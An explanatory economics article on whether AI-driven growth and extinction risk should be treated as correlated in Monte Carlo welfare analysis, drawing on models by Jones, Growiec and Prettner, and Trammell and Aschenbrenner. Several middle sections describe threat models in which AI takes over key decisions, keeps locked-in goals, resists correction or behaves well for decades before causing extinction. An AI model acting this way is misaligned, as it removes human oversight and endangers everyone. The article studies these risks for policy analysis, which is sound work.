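# Correlation between AI's growth gains and catastrophe risk in Monte Carlo welfare analysis

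## The growth-versus-extinction calculation and how a Monte Carlo run handles it

Welfare analysis is the part of economics that ranks policies by how well off they leave people. Economists who apply it to advanced artificial intelligence have to weigh two possible effects that have no obvious common unit. AI may make living standards grow several times faster than they do now. It may also kill everyone, through misuse or because systems escape human control. Nobody knows how large either effect would be, so economists use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with many different guesses, and study the spread of the answers.

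Each repetition of the simulation needs a value for growth and a value for danger, and the analyst must decide whether to draw them separately or together. Drawing them separately assumes that the two are unrelated. If the AI systems that bring the most growth also tend to be the most dangerous, separate draws produce too many futures with fast growth and hardly any danger.

The calculation depends on two quantities. The AI growth rate, g, is the yearly growth of consumption per person while advanced AI is in use, if humanity survives. The hazard rate, δ, is the yearly probability that AI causes human extinction while it is in use.

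### A simple model of growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, gives a simple model of the trade-off between growth and extinction risk. *American Economic Review: Insights* published a version in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. In the model, a society starts with consumption per person c0 and chooses how many years, T, to use advanced AI. Consumption then reaches c = c0·exp(gT), and the survival probability, S, is exp(−δT). With growth, g, at 10% a year and extinction risk, δ, at 1% a year, ten years of use multiply consumption by 2.7 and leave a 90% chance of survival.

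Jones leaves out almost everything else. All the growth and all the danger arrive at once, so T is more like intensity of use than calendar time. Survivors consume c forever after. Population size and the discount rate (the rate at which the calculation marks down future welfare) scale the gains and the losses equally, so they cancel.

The calculation also needs a utility function, which converts consumption into well-being. Jones uses u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1. Here γ is risk aversion, meaning how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. When γ is above 1, the consumption term is negative, so without a positive constant ū every life would count as worse than death. Yearly utility also cannot exceed ū when γ is above 1, however much people consume.

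The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c), where u(c) is the utility from consumption c. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American today. Policymakers value a statistical life at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. That is about six times consumption per person, which is around $40,000.

The decision rule follows from asking what one more year of AI use would do. It destroys everything with probability δ, a loss worth δ·v(c) years of consumption per person. It raises consumption by the fraction g. Continuing pays while g exceeds δ·v(c), and the best stopping point is the consumption level c* at which

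v(c*) = g/δ.

The right-hand side is the benefit-cost ratio of AI. When γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises with consumption, so a society that keeps growing eventually becomes too rich to want the gamble. The table gives Jones's results for g = 10%.

| Risk aversion γ | Hazard rate δ | Best number of years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Overall chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 1% | 40 | 55 | 33% |
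| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The top row can be checked by hand. With log utility, the value of a year of life is v(c) = 6 + log c, where today's consumption is 1. It reaches the benefit-cost ratio of 10 when log c has risen by 4, which is a 55-fold increase in consumption. That takes 40 years at 10% annual growth, and the probability of survival over that time is exp(−0.4), or 0.67. A planner with these preferences therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption rises by only 57%.

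Doubling the hazard rate to 2% lowers the benefit-cost ratio to 5, below the starting value of a year of life, which is 6 times annual consumption. The expected loss from the first year of use would then be 12% of a year's consumption, against a gain of 10%. When γ is 1 or more, the value of a year of life only rises as consumption grows, so stopping at once is best for every γ in the table. The same is true at any hazard rate above δ = 1.67%. Jones writes that his two hazard rates are "completely made up", and under log utility, moving from the lower rate to the higher one cuts the best number of years of use from forty to zero. That number keeps rising as the rate falls below 1%. For example, under log utility it equals 1/δ − 6/g, which at δ = 0.5% gives 140 years, with a 50% chance of extinction and consumption more than a million times today's level.

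*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an extension of the model written for effective altruists (people who look for the most effective ways of doing good), finds that the case for accepting high risk weakens once the model allows a society to grow without AI. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York gives a reason to accept more risk. Studies find that the value people put on their lives rises by 0.5% to 1% when income rises by 1%, which implies a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8, lower than any value in the table. At γ = 0.5, the formula above makes v(c) fall from 6 towards 2 as people grow richer, so with a benefit-cost ratio of 10 society never reaches the stopping point. The caution in the table's lower rows also depends on AI's benefits being extra consumption. Jones finds that far larger risks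 can be acceptable if AI lengthens lives.

### From one answer to a spread of answers

A single answer has little value when the inputs are this uncertain. A Monte Carlo run gives each uncertain input a probability distribution over a range of values. The computer picks a value for each input at random from its distribution, solves the model and records the result. Each set of values is called a draw. After thousands or millions of draws, the analyst can calculate the average result, the spread and the share of results on either side of a threshold.

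Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and asks the related question of what share of GDP a society should spend each year to make extinction less likely. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

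The model has a single extinction risk, at the end of a period of some years. Spending can remove part of that risk, with diminishing returns, but no amount of spending can remove the rest. Jones gives each of the five uncertain inputs a uniform distribution, so every value in its range is equally likely.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk if society spends nothing | 1% | 0 to 2% |
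| Share of that risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Part of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Length of the period, in years | 10 | 5 to 20 |

He keeps risk aversion at 2 and gives future generations no weight. The extinction risk here is a single probability for the whole period, whereas δ in the earlier model is a yearly rate, so comparing the percentages directly would be misleading. A 2% risk is about 0.2% a year over ten years, or 0.4% a year over five, so the entire range lies below the smaller of the two hazard rates in the 2024 model.

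In each draw, the computer calculates the best spending share for one set of inputs. With every input at its baseline, that share is 15.8% of GDP a year. Halving the extinction risk to 0.5% lowers it to 8.3%. At 0.1% the best share is zero, because the safety gained from even the first dollar is worth less than the consumption given up. Jones derives an approximate test for when the best share is zero. The test multiplies the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate by the length of the period, and then by what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best share is zero. The baseline product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. With an extinction risk ten times smaller, it is 0.3.

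Across 10 million draws, the best share averages 8.1% of GDP. It is zero in 33.1% of draws and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, so a smaller positive share is best in fewer than 2%. When Jones reran the simulation with modest concern for a future population the size of the present one, the average rose to 18.4%. Letting the extinction risk range up to 10% raised it to 20.7%.

The average best share of 8.1% is about half the 15.8% the model gives with baseline inputs, even though the baselines are at or near the middle of their ranges. This is because unfavorable values lower the best share more than favorable values raise it. If spending can remove only 20% of the risk, the best share falls from 15.8% to 5.9%, but if it can remove 80%, the share rises only to 20.8%. Such results depend on which input values occur together, which a list of ranges doesn't specify.

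Ten million draws make the random error in the average negligible, under 0.02 of a percentage point on the most pessimistic assumption about the spread, but they can't correct a badly chosen range. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, gives a reason to doubt Jones's range for the value of a life. The method treats the loss of humanity as the sum of individual deaths, and she observes that societies may not in practice pay on that basis. From what the United States has spent on asteroid defence and the risk it has removed, she infers a value of about $0.75 million per American life over ten years, against the $7.5 million that corresponds to Jones's baseline. She calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and low spending may reflect how poorly the public grasps small probabilities. Still, Jones's range is $5 million to $15 million, so no draw from it will come close to her estimate.

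The March 2025 paper gives a range for each input but does not specify how the inputs vary together. Jones's slides of August 2025 use the same ranges, report the same results and also leave this unspecified. Jones (2025), the version since published as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the cases considered. Gilson (2026), an article for Stanford's business school, describes the same 10 million simulations and average of slightly more than 8%. The natural reading is that the computer drew each input independently.

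The AI growth rate is not among the five inputs. AI may make income in the model grow quickly, but Jones takes the income path as given. The benefits of AI enter the random draws only through the upper part of the range for the value of life, where he allows for longer lives. Correlating AI's gains with its dangers in this study would therefore require correlating the value of life with extinction risk, which could change the spending result.

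### Not knowing the odds, and the odds themselves

These calculations involve two kinds of chance that are easy to confuse. The first is whether extinction occurs. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, humanity survives 40 years of AI use with probability 0.67. The second is ignorance about the hazard rate itself. Lashkari makes the same distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not.

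A Monte Carlo run of the kind Jones uses represents only uncertainty about the inputs. It doesn't simulate whether extinction happens, because the formula exp(−δT) already averages over survival and extinction. Each draw returns the expected welfare, or the best decision, for one set of inputs. The 33.1% of draws with zero spending is therefore the share of input sets for which spending nothing is best, not the probability of extinction.

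An analyst could also simulate whether extinction occurs, using a weighted coin toss in each draw. Under log utility with δ at 1% and 40 years of use, the toss would return a utility of 10 about two times in three and 0 otherwise. Over many tosses the average settles at 6.7, which the formula gives directly. The tosses add noise and make the spread of results harder to interpret, since a low value might come from a dangerous set of inputs or from bad luck in a fairly safe one.

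The distinction affects decisions too. Suppose that g is 10%, utility is logarithmic and δ is either 1% or 2% with equal odds. The best choice is 40 years of AI use if δ is 1% and none if it is 2%. A society that must choose before it knows δ should maximise welfare averaged over both cases, which means using AI for about 7.5 years. Using it for 20 years, the average of the two best choices, would give an expected utility of 5.96, slightly worse than the 6 from not using AI at all. The 8.1% in the 2025 study is the same type of average, because in each draw Jones finds the best spending for a planner who knows that draw's inputs.

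Lashkari also raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, where people decline to put odds on the hazard rates and guard against the worst one they consider possible. In the example, the worst rate is 2%, and the best choice is never to start. A Monte Carlo run can't represent this attitude because it needs a probability for every uncertain input. Chevalier doubts that the public can judge whether governments spend enough on AI safety when the probability of disaster is "subjective and uncertain".

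Confusing the two kinds of chance also makes it unclear what a correlation between growth and catastrophe means. Within any single draw, extinction rules out high consumption because dead people consume nothing. This is true in every model, so it doesn't show whether AI that produces faster growth is also more dangerous. The correlation that matters for a simulation is the one between g and δ across draws.

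### Ranges for each number, odds for each pair

The marginal distribution of an uncertain number gives its possible values and their odds, without regard to any other number. The joint distribution of several uncertain numbers gives the odds of each combination of values. The marginals do not determine the joint distribution. Suppose, for example, that g is 5% or 15% with equal odds, and δ is 0.5% or 1.5% with equal odds.

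| Combination | Benefit-cost ratio g/δ | Independent draws | Positive dependence | Negative dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 5%, δ = 0.5% | 10 | 25% | 45% | 5% |
| g = 5%, δ = 1.5% | 3.3 | 25% | 5% | 45% |
| g = 15%, δ = 0.5% | 30 | 25% | 5% | 45% |
| g = 15%, δ = 1.5% | 10 | 25% | 45% | 5% |

In each of the three right-hand columns, half the draws have fast growth and half have the high hazard rate. The marginal distributions are therefore the same in all three, but the share of draws with both fast growth and high hazard can be anything from 0 to 50%. Drawing the two numbers independently fixes that share at 25%. Independence is therefore an assumption about the world, even when it enters a simulation only because the analyst didn't specify a correlation. Jones wrote in 2023 that the growth and the danger are correlated, but his simple model holds both g and δ fixed, so it doesn't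 need a joint distribution.

Positive dependence means that fast AI growth and a high hazard rate tend to occur in the same draws. Under negative dependence, fast growth tends to come with a low hazard rate. Analysts with the same view can report opposite signs if one measures the hazard rate δ and the other measures the survival probability S. For a given number of years of AI use, a high δ means a low S, so positive dependence between g and δ is negative dependence between g and S.

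The choice of column affects how often AI passes the simple model's test. Under that test, starting to use AI is worthwhile when the benefit-cost ratio exceeds 6, and only slow growth combined with a high hazard rate fails. AI passes in 75% of draws if growth and the hazard rate are independent, in 95% under the positive dependence in the table and in 55% under the negative. Positive dependence raises the pass rate because it makes draws with slow growth and a high hazard rate rare. It also makes draws with fast growth and a low hazard rate rare, but the pass rate counts every pass equally, however large the gains.

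## Why growth gains and catastrophe risk may be linked

In the September 2023 draft of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones wrote that AI's potential to raise living standards and its potential to end human life "are correlated". He reasoned that AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten humanity, but he offered no evidence. Economists have modelled several mechanisms that could link growth gains and catastrophe risk, some of which would make the correlation negative.

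Some mechanisms link growth and catastrophe risk across possible worlds. If nobody knows how capable AI will become, a world with very capable AI may have a high growth rate and a high hazard rate, while a world with weak AI has low values of both. Each draw in the simulation represents one possible world, so drawing the two rates independently misses this correlation.

Other mechanisms work over time within a single world, as when the hazard rate rises while the economy grows. These belong in the formula solved for each draw. Mechanisms that work through policy, in which people respond to danger by using AI less or paying for protection, belong in the part of the model that chooses the policy. An analyst who includes a mechanism in the formula and also correlates the draws to account for it counts it twice.

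| Channel | Dependence between growth and danger | Where it operates |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI brings more growth and more danger | Positive | Across possible worlds |
| AI proves to be an ordinary technology, with little of either | Positive | Across possible worlds |
| Danger mounts as output grows | Positive | Over time within one world |
| Faster progress is more dangerous each year | Positive | Within one world, and across worlds that differ in speed |
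| Well-aligned AI is safer and more useful | Negative | Across possible worlds |
| Richer societies buy more safety | Negative in the long run | Over time, through policy |
| Society withholds AI that it judges dangerous | Negative | Through policy |

### More capable AI may bring more of both

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives a mechanism for Jones's claim. P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. The paper divides the inputs to production into hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions. Software here includes human thought as well as computer programs. Production needs both hardware and software, so a shortage of either limits output, however much there is of the other.

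As long as some mental tasks still need people, human thought is the scarce input, and long-run growth depends on making people more productive. Growiec and Prettner put growth in that case at 1.75% a year, based on historical data. If AI can do every mental task, that limit disappears because firms can keep adding computers per person, and output grows about as fast as the stock of computers and robots. From the past pace of improvement in computing hardware, they expect growth of 20% to 30% a year, and they simulate rates from 5% to 40%.

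Production also relies on the mental work of running companies, armies and governments. Growiec and Prettner argue that if people keep making the decisions, their slowness becomes the new bottleneck and growth doesn't explode. They conclude that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, in which AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer intervene. In their model, AI can cause extinction only through a takeover, so the development that brings the fastest growth also exposes humanity to the risk of extinction.

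This makes positive dependence plausible, but not necessarily close. Extinction in the model requires both takeover and misalignment, meaning that the AI's goals conflict with long-run human flourishing, either from the start or later. If an aligned AI takes over, growth can therefore reach 30% with no extinction risk from AI. Growiec and Prettner also leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which could make AI dangerous without any growth boom. For example, a group that used a fairly limited system to design a pathogen would raise δ without raising g.

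The claim that human control must hold back growth is also an assumption. If people could keep a veto over a few crucial decisions without slowing growth much, fast growth wouldn't require AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner respond that firms that insist on human decisions lose ground to competitors that don't, and that armies face the same pressure. This competition is a reason to expect people to give up control, but it doesn't show how much a few human checks would slow growth.

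Many economists doubt that AI will bring either explosive growth or extinction. In Growiec and Prettner's "more of the same" scenario, AI never becomes able to do all human work. They cite estimates by Daron Acemoglu and others that AI limited to narrow applications would raise growth by a small to moderate amount. They assign this scenario no extinction risk from AI.

The sceptical view predicts that AI will bring little growth and little danger. Giving this view some probability creates positive dependence between growth gains and catastrophe risk, because both are low in the same draws. An analyst who is certain of it has hardly any variation to correlate. Suppose, for example, that AI is equally likely to be ordinary or transformative. In the ordinary world, the growth gain g is 2% and the catastrophe risk δ is 0.01%. In the transformative world, g is 20% and δ is 2%. The benefit-cost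 ratio, g/δ, is therefore 200 in the ordinary world and 10 in the transformative one.

If growth and the hazard rate were drawn independently, half of the draws would match neither view. A quarter would have 20% growth with a hazard rate of 0.01%, a growth-to-hazard ratio of 2,000. Another quarter would have 2% growth with a hazard rate of 2%, a ratio of 1. The analyst's uncertainty about which view of AI is right is enough to link the two numbers, even without a theory of how growth causes danger.

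### Danger that mounts with output

Growth itself may add to catastrophe risk as it accumulates. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that has taken over with good goals but whose management of the economy has unforeseen side effects. They describe events that could trigger a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or the release of a bioweapon. They also describe slow damage to people's bodies, from pollution for example, and to their minds, such as from a loss of purpose in an automated world. An AI that could revise its goals would respond as the danger became clear, but one with locked-in goals might not, and the hazard rate would then keep rising with consumption.

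They use two formulas for the hazard rate. In both, consumption C is a multiple of a subsistence minimum, so that C = 1 is the level at which life is barely sustainable. Under the first formula, the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption:

δ(t) = ε·log C(t)

The number ε sets how dangerous extra consumption is. If consumption starts at C0 and grows at rate g, the formula becomes δ(t) = ε·(log C0 + g·t), so the hazard rate rises by a constant εg every year. When C0 = 1, the probability of surviving t years is exp(−εg·t²/2), and the expected time until extinction is √(π/(2εg)). With ε at 0.001, extinction is eventually certain whether growth is 10% or 30% a year, but the expected time until it happens is 125 years at 10% and 72 years at 30%.

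Under the second formula the hazard rate can't exceed a ceiling, m:

δ(t) = m·(1 − exp(−κ·(C(t) − 1)))

Here κ determines how quickly the hazard rate approaches the ceiling, and Growiec and Prettner set it at 0.00005. They then ask how much danger a planner would accept before preferring a world without transformative AI, where growth stays at 1.75% and AI poses no extinction risk. The table shows their results for a 3% discount rate. They write risk aversion as θ rather than γ.

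| Risk aversion γ | Highest acceptable ε, growth 10% | Highest acceptable ε, growth 30% | Highest acceptable ceiling m, growth 10% | Highest acceptable ceiling m, growth 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0018 | 0.0048 | 2.8% a year | 8.9% a year |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | 0.66% a year | 1.7% a year |
| 1.5 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.006% a year | 0.009% a year |
| 2 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.00003% a year | 0.00004% a year |

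The planner accepts very large risks when risk aversion (γ) is below 1 and almost none when it is above 1. With γ at 0.7 and growth at 30%, the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 8.9% a year, which implies more than an even chance of extinction within a decade. Tripling growth from 10% to 30% roughly triples the highest acceptable risk when γ is 0.7, but raises it by only about 40% when γ is 1.5, because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1.

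The upper limit on utility explains the direction of the result, but its extreme size depends on where Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero, which is at the subsistence minimum. Their log-utility results are consistent with a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 1.5, utility at that starting point is already above 99% of its upper limit, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration. A planner who values life that highly will refuse nearly any gamble that risks lives for more consumption.

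Setting the value of a year of life at 6, as Jones does, while keeping their growth rates, discount rate and γ of 1.5, gives a highest acceptable constant hazard rate of about 0.54% a year. Their comparable figure is 0.009%, about 60 times lower. The two can be compared because, at 30% growth, their bounded hazard rate nears its ceiling within a few years and behaves like a constant afterwards. A planner with a γ of 1.5 is still more cautious than one with log utility, but the near-zero tolerance for risk comes largely from the value placed on life.

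Under mounting danger, the hazard rate rises over time within one world. An analyst can put the formula into the model, draw ε and g independently, and calculate the hazard rate for each year. But many models use one constant δ per draw. If that δ replaces the rising path with its average, it has to be higher in draws with higher g. With ε at 0.001 and consumption starting at C0 = 1, the average hazard rate over 40 years is 0.2% if growth is 10% and 0.6% if growth is 30%.

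### Danger from the speed of progress

A technology can be dangerous because it exists or because it is being introduced for the first time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes these two dangers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that state risk is the danger of remaining in a vulnerable condition, such as exposure to asteroid strikes, and that it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. Transition risk, also called step risk, comes with a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI.

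The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an investment firm, turned this distinction into hazard functions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write A for the level of technology and Ȧ for the amount by which it rises in a year. Leaving safety policy aside, their transition-risk formula is

δ = k·A^α·Ȧ^ζ

where k sets the overall level of danger and α sets how danger depends on the level of technology already reached. The exponent ζ measures how the hazard rate responds to speed. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time needed to cover a given stretch of progress. The total danger of that stretch therefore changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1).

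If we assume for simplicity that consumption grows in step with technology and that, at a given speed, every proportional advance is equally dangerous, the formula reduces to δ = k·g^ζ. The table starts from 10% growth and a 1% hazard rate, which give a benefit-cost ratio of 10, and then doubles the growth rate.

| Exponent ζ | Hazard rate when growth doubles to 20% | Total danger of the same advance | Benefit-cost ratio g/δ |
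|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.7 times as large | 14 |
| 1 | 2% | unchanged | 10 |
| 2 | 4% | twice as large | 5 |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that Jones's models implicitly set ζ to 1, so the growth rate g and the hazard rate δ rise and fall in exact proportion. This dependence does not affect how much total growth and risk the society accepts. In Jones's simple model with log utility, doubling growth to 20% and the hazard rate to 2% shortens AI use from 40 years to 20. The society reaches the same 55-fold gain in consumption and the same 33% chance of extinction, but in half the time. A strong correlation between the yearly rates may therefore mean only that some possible worlds move faster than others. The dependence matters in this model only if the benefit-cost ratio varies.

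When ζ is 2, doubling the speed cuts the ratio to 5, which is below the value of a year of life in Jones's calibration, so a society would do best not to start. In their December 2025 revision, quoted in a post on a business site (2PM's *Strategy*, 2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, which corresponds to ζ above 1. Without that convexity, running the same experiments sooner leaves the total danger unchanged.

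Faster growth may raise catastrophe risk, and one reason is that some safety work needs calendar time. Growiec and Prettner argue that competition between AI developers leaves researchers little time to solve alignment, and that they must succeed on the first critical attempt because an AI that has taken over won't let anyone correct it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. The hazard rate is A·x, where A is the level of technology and x falls with time as 1/(1+t)². If technology grows as (1+t)^0.5, the hazard summed over all time is 2, which leaves a 13.5% chance of permanent survival. If it grows as (1+t)^0.8, the sum is 5 and the chance is 0.7%. If it grows as 1+t or faster, the sum is infinite and extinction is certain.

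The opposite case, where ζ is below 1, arises when experiments can share protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which guards against accidents at any number of laboratories for the same cost. They add that their formula overstates this advantage, because each laboratory also needs its own safety equipment.

This channel links growth and risk within a single world whenever progress speeds up or slows down, and across draws when each draw has its own speed. The correlation across draws may be weak even if the mechanism is strong, because k is also uncertain. For example, suppose ζ is 1 and the analyst is unsure of g by a factor of about 1.6 either way and of k by a factor of about 4.5 (standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 in the logarithms). The correlation between the logarithms of g and δ is then only 0.32.

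### Well-aligned AI may be both safer and more useful

The channels described so far make growth and danger rise together, but better alignment may raise growth gains while lowering risk. A system that reliably does what people want is less likely to harm them and more useful to them. In Growiec and Prettner's best scenario, an AI that shares human goals and stays correctable produces explosive growth with no extinction risk from AI. In one of their failure scenarios, the AI spends the economy's output on something people don't need, so people gain nothing from the rapid growth in production.

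The link is weaker in Growiec and Prettner's calculations than in this description. They use the same growth rate for a safe AI and for one that behaves well for decades and then causes extinction, so in the second case people enjoy the full gains until the disaster. A system can be extremely useful for years and still carry an undetected danger, so usefulness is limited evidence of safety. The argument for negative dependence requires a flaw that reduces the benefits before it kills anyone, such as unreliability that discourages people from trusting the system with important work.

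Growiec and Prettner rely on Bostrom's principle that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a smarter system need not be better aligned. That suggests treating capability and alignment as separate unknowns. Greater capability raises both the growth gain g and the catastrophe risk δ, while better alignment raises g and lowers δ. Whether g and δ are positively or negatively correlated therefore depends on how uncertain the analyst is about capability and about alignment.

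Suppose, for example, that capability Z and alignment L are independent, and that log g varies as Z + 0.5·L and log δ as Z − L. The covariance of the two logarithms is then Var(Z) − 0.5·Var(L). If Z and L both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is +0.32. If the standard deviation of L is 2, the correlation is −0.32. Two economists could therefore agree on every mechanism and still disagree about whether to correlate the draws positively or negatively, if one is less sure about alignment than the other.

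Capability and alignment both vary across possible worlds, so any correlation between growth gains and catastrophe risk is a correlation across Monte Carlo draws. Theory alone can't determine whether capability or alignment varies more, but surveys and measurements can help.

### Richer societies may buy more safety

Jones describes his 2016 paper as arguing that, as people get richer, it may be best to slow economic growth or redirect innovation towards life-saving technologies. The reason is that the value of life rises with consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same reasoning to work out how the hazard rate changes over time.

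In their state-risk model, technology A grows at a constant rate g and sets the most that people could consume. Each year a planner chooses a fraction x of that maximum and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky methods of production. The hazard rate is

δ = k·A^α·x^β

with β above 1 and greater than α, and α above zero. More advanced technology is more dangerous if policy stays the same. Because β exceeds α, society can still lower the hazard rate while keeping consumption level, by putting all the gains from new technology into safety.

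Early on, the planner sets x at 1 and spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rate rises at αg a year. Eventually the future becomes valuable enough, and extra consumption unimportant enough, that the planner starts giving up some consumption for safety, and x falls from then on. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually declines at a rate approaching (β−α)(γ−1)g/(β+γ−1). Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve economists use to describe pollution rising with early industry and falling as countries get richer.

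Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on risk aversion, γ. Humanity has a positive chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1. At γ = 1 the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the total hazard over time to stay finite. Below 1 it settles at a constant positive level, so extinction is eventually certain, and faster growth can shorten the expected life of civilisation. A γ above 1 makes the planner in this model willing to spend on safety, and it is also why Growiec and Prettner's planner is so reluctant to accept AI.

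For their main example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set g at 2%, γ at 1.5, α at 1 and β at 2, with a hazard rate today of about 0.1% a year. In this example, the hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now, and the probability of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology and then continuing at the usual pace raises that probability by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten years at a dangerous stage. The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes in its abstract that the risk-minimising growth rate of technology "is typically positive and may easily be high".

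In this model, whether faster growth comes with more or less catastrophe risk can depend on the period studied. In the model's example, danger peaks when technology is about 1.65 times today's level. If that peak stays fixed, reaching it at 2% growth takes 25 years and carries a total risk of about 3.2%, while reaching it at 10% growth takes five years and carries about 0.65%. Over the first five years alone, however, the slow-growing world faces a risk of only about 0.53%, because it hasn't yet reached the more dangerous technologies. Fast growth would therefore look slightly riskier in a five-year simulation but much safer in one that runs until the peak.

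There are good reasons to doubt that greater wealth will improve safety this reliably. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose paper is condensed in the forum post *Summary*, objects that the 2020 version of the model makes consumption the source of danger. He thinks technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks, in which case a willingness to consume less might not reduce them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that the newer model, where danger depends directly on technology, withstands this criticism. It does remove the original difficulty, but it assumes that giving up consumption can still reduce danger from technology at any level of advancement.

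Rivalry is a more serious problem. A country that fears conquest may spend on dangerous technology however rich it becomes, because it weighs the danger against losing a war. Carl Shulman appears to have made this point in a comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy can reduce or reverse their result, and they note that Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider current policy far from optimal. Greater wealth also leads to more safety only if people are still in charge. In Growiec and Prettner's scenario of mounting danger, an AI with locked-in goals takes no protective measures, so more wealth increases the danger without improving safety.

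This channel works over time and through policy, so an analyst should model spending on safety directly. A negative correlation between the draws would be a crude substitute, and it might have the wrong sign in a simulation of the next few years.

### Society may withhold dangerous AI

People may also refuse to use a system they judge too dangerous, in which case they don't get its benefits. In Jones's simple model, doubling the hazard rate to 2% makes it best not to use AI at all, so people never get the 10% growth it would still have produced. Delay is a milder response, and Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have shown that it can be the best one when the harm is partly irreversible.

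Trammell and Aschenbrenner's policy variable x allows partial restriction. Once their planner has begun to limit consumption, the best choice of x falls as the danger constant k rises, in proportion to k^(−1/(β+γ−1)). With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the exponent is −0.4. If technology proves ten times as dangerous as expected, and the value of the future doesn't change, the planner cuts consumption to about 40% of what it would have been. The hazard rate rises by a factor of only 1.6, because the restrictions remove most of the added danger. Across possible worlds, more dangerous technology leads to lower consumption and a somewhat higher hazard rate, so the two are negatively dependent.

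A complete ban on AI eliminates both its growth and its danger, so growth and danger would rise together in a comparison of worlds that ban AI with worlds that use it. The negative relation is between how dangerous AI would be if used and how much growth people get from it.

The strength of this response depends on who decides and how well they can judge the danger. Growiec and Prettner think that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably decide, that these people seem unusually willing to take existential risks, and that competition may push them to go ahead despite the danger. Under those conditions, developers might release dangerous systems almost as readily as safe ones.

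Withholding a system changes T, the number of years AI is in use, but not g or δ, which describe growth and danger during those years. A simulation that lets the planner choose T in each draw already includes this effect, so adding a negative correlation between g and δ would count it twice. If the simulation uses the same T in every draw, the analyst can instead shorten T in draws where δ is high, and use the correlation between g and δ only for mechanisms that change the technology itself.

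## What surveys and measurements show about the link

Theory alone doesn't settle whether growth and catastrophe risk rise together across possible worlds. Researchers can get evidence by asking forecasters how much of each they expect if AI progress is slow and if it is fast. If forecasters expect more of both in the fast world, their beliefs imply positive dependence between the two.

### Growth and catastrophe under similar scenarios

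In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast US GDP growth under three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can, for example, write literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days. The moderate scenario lies in between. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) and 401 members of the public.

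The matching forecasts of catastrophe come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Institute asked its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about slow and rapid scenarios much like those in the growth survey. A catastrophe here means that AI kills over 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives economists' median answers for growth and AI experts' median answers for everything else. The slow-scenario growth figure is from the growth survey, as reported by Morningstar, an investment research firm.

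| Forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly US GDP growth by 2050 | 2% | 3.5% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
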